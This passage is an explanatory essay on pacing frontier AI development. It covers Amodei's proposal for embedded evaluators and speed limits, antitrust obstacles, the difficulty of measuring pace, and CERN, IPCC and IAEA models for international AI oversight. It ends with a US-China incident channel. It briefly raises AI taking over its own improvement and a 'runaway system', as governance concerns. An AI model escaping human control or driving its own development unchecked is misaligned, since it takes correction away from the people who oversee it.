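Embedded evaluators were the first step of Amodei's plan. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI development, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei wants companies to spend longer making each model safe, not to stop training. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Employees of AI companies have supported pacing in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which his essay links to.

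Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now considers models a rich source of evidence and worries that AI is speeding up its own development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. The legislation would also require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators.

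American antitrust law is an obstacle to a private agreement. Competitors that jointly delay their products are restraining trade, and a concern for safety might not excuse them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price because, they argued, cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence and left it to Congress to decide whether competition was harmful. There is good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, which spared them from competing to make cleaner cars.

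Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a shared speed limit could protect their lead over smaller rivals. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support, which the Defense Production Act's antitrust defence might provide. Common testing standards are legally safer than speed limits because courts usually weigh the benefits of industry standards against their effects on competition.

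The companies would also have to agree on how to measure pace. Suppose they promise to do no more than double their training compute each year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third. The effective increase would be

2 × 3 = 6 times a year.

If AI systems then found still better methods, progress would accelerate even if every company kept its promise. A limit on compute would therefore fail to address much of what worries Amodei. Evaluators inside the companies could look at the research itself, including how much of it AI does, but they would need a shared way to judge it. Each company would also have to trust the evaluators at its competitors.

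In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argues that companies should begin voluntarily because laws take time, and that permanent evaluators would make the companies' promises easier to verify. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that a slowdown does not let it overtake the United States. If an offer of restraint came with tighter chip controls, Chinese developers might reasonably see it as an attempt to hold them back.

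### A CERN, an IPCC or an IAEA for AI

*Advanced AI governance* lists international research hubs and international governing institutions as separate kinds of proposal. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a research hub. Twelve countries founded it in 1954 to share equipment that none could easily afford alone. Its convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results public. The arrangement works because particle physics is expensive and its discoveries have little immediate commercial or military value.

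Frontier AI is also expensive, but private investors already pay for it because they expect to sell the results. Governments want it for their armed forces, and publishing the weights of a dangerous model would defeat the purpose of a safety project. A shared laboratory makes more sense for research on testing and control, which countries can publish more safely. Wallsten contrasts the billions that a "CERN for AI" would need with his own proposal, an independent institute with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year. It would be hard for a government to abolish, and it would develop basic concepts for governing AI, as the RAND Corporation did for nuclear strategy over roughly 15 years. Wallsten says the institute would not need access to companies' models or training data. But one of its jobs would be to assess whether safety frameworks constrain developers, so it would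 probably have to rely on evaluators embedded in the companies for much of its evidence.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) relies on volunteer scientists to assess published research and does none of its own. Governments approve the summary line by line, which makes it difficult for them to disown the findings later. This method depends on a large public literature and on measurements that no polluter controls, but much of the best evidence about AI belongs to the companies developing it. The IPCC is also slow. Its sixth assessment began in 2015, before the first GPT model, and ended in March 2023, the month GPT-4 was released.

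The United Nations has adapted this model. In 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, who serve as individuals and report every year. The United States voted against appointing them in February 2026. An annual report suits AI better than a seven-year cycle, but the panel cannot make a company hand over its test results. Neither can the separate International AI Safety Report, which is led by AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and supported by more than 30 countries. Both could draw on more evidence if embedded evaluators published regularly.

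People who want AI inspections take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors use measurements, seals and cameras to check that nobody has diverted it to weapons. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it. Inspections are possible because bomb material is scarce, detectable and hard to produce. Even so, inspectors missed much of Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War.

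AI chips meet this condition in part, but finished models do not. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

The political bargain would also be harder to reach. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons, while other members agreed not to acquire any and received help with civilian nuclear power. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, but the treaty never required the nuclear powers to accept inspections.

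Existing arrangements are much more modest. Nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. Its members have tested the same models together to compare their methods, which would be useful preparation for inspections because two countries cannot enforce a limit that they measure differently. In December 2025, the members, which do not include China, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

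The United States and China therefore have to deal with each other directly. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced after the September 2026 summit could let one government explain a runaway system before the other mistook it for an attack. The channel needs no inspectors or common measure of danger, so it is easier to set up than an agency. The governments also agreed to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. The United States called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in its announcement, while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.
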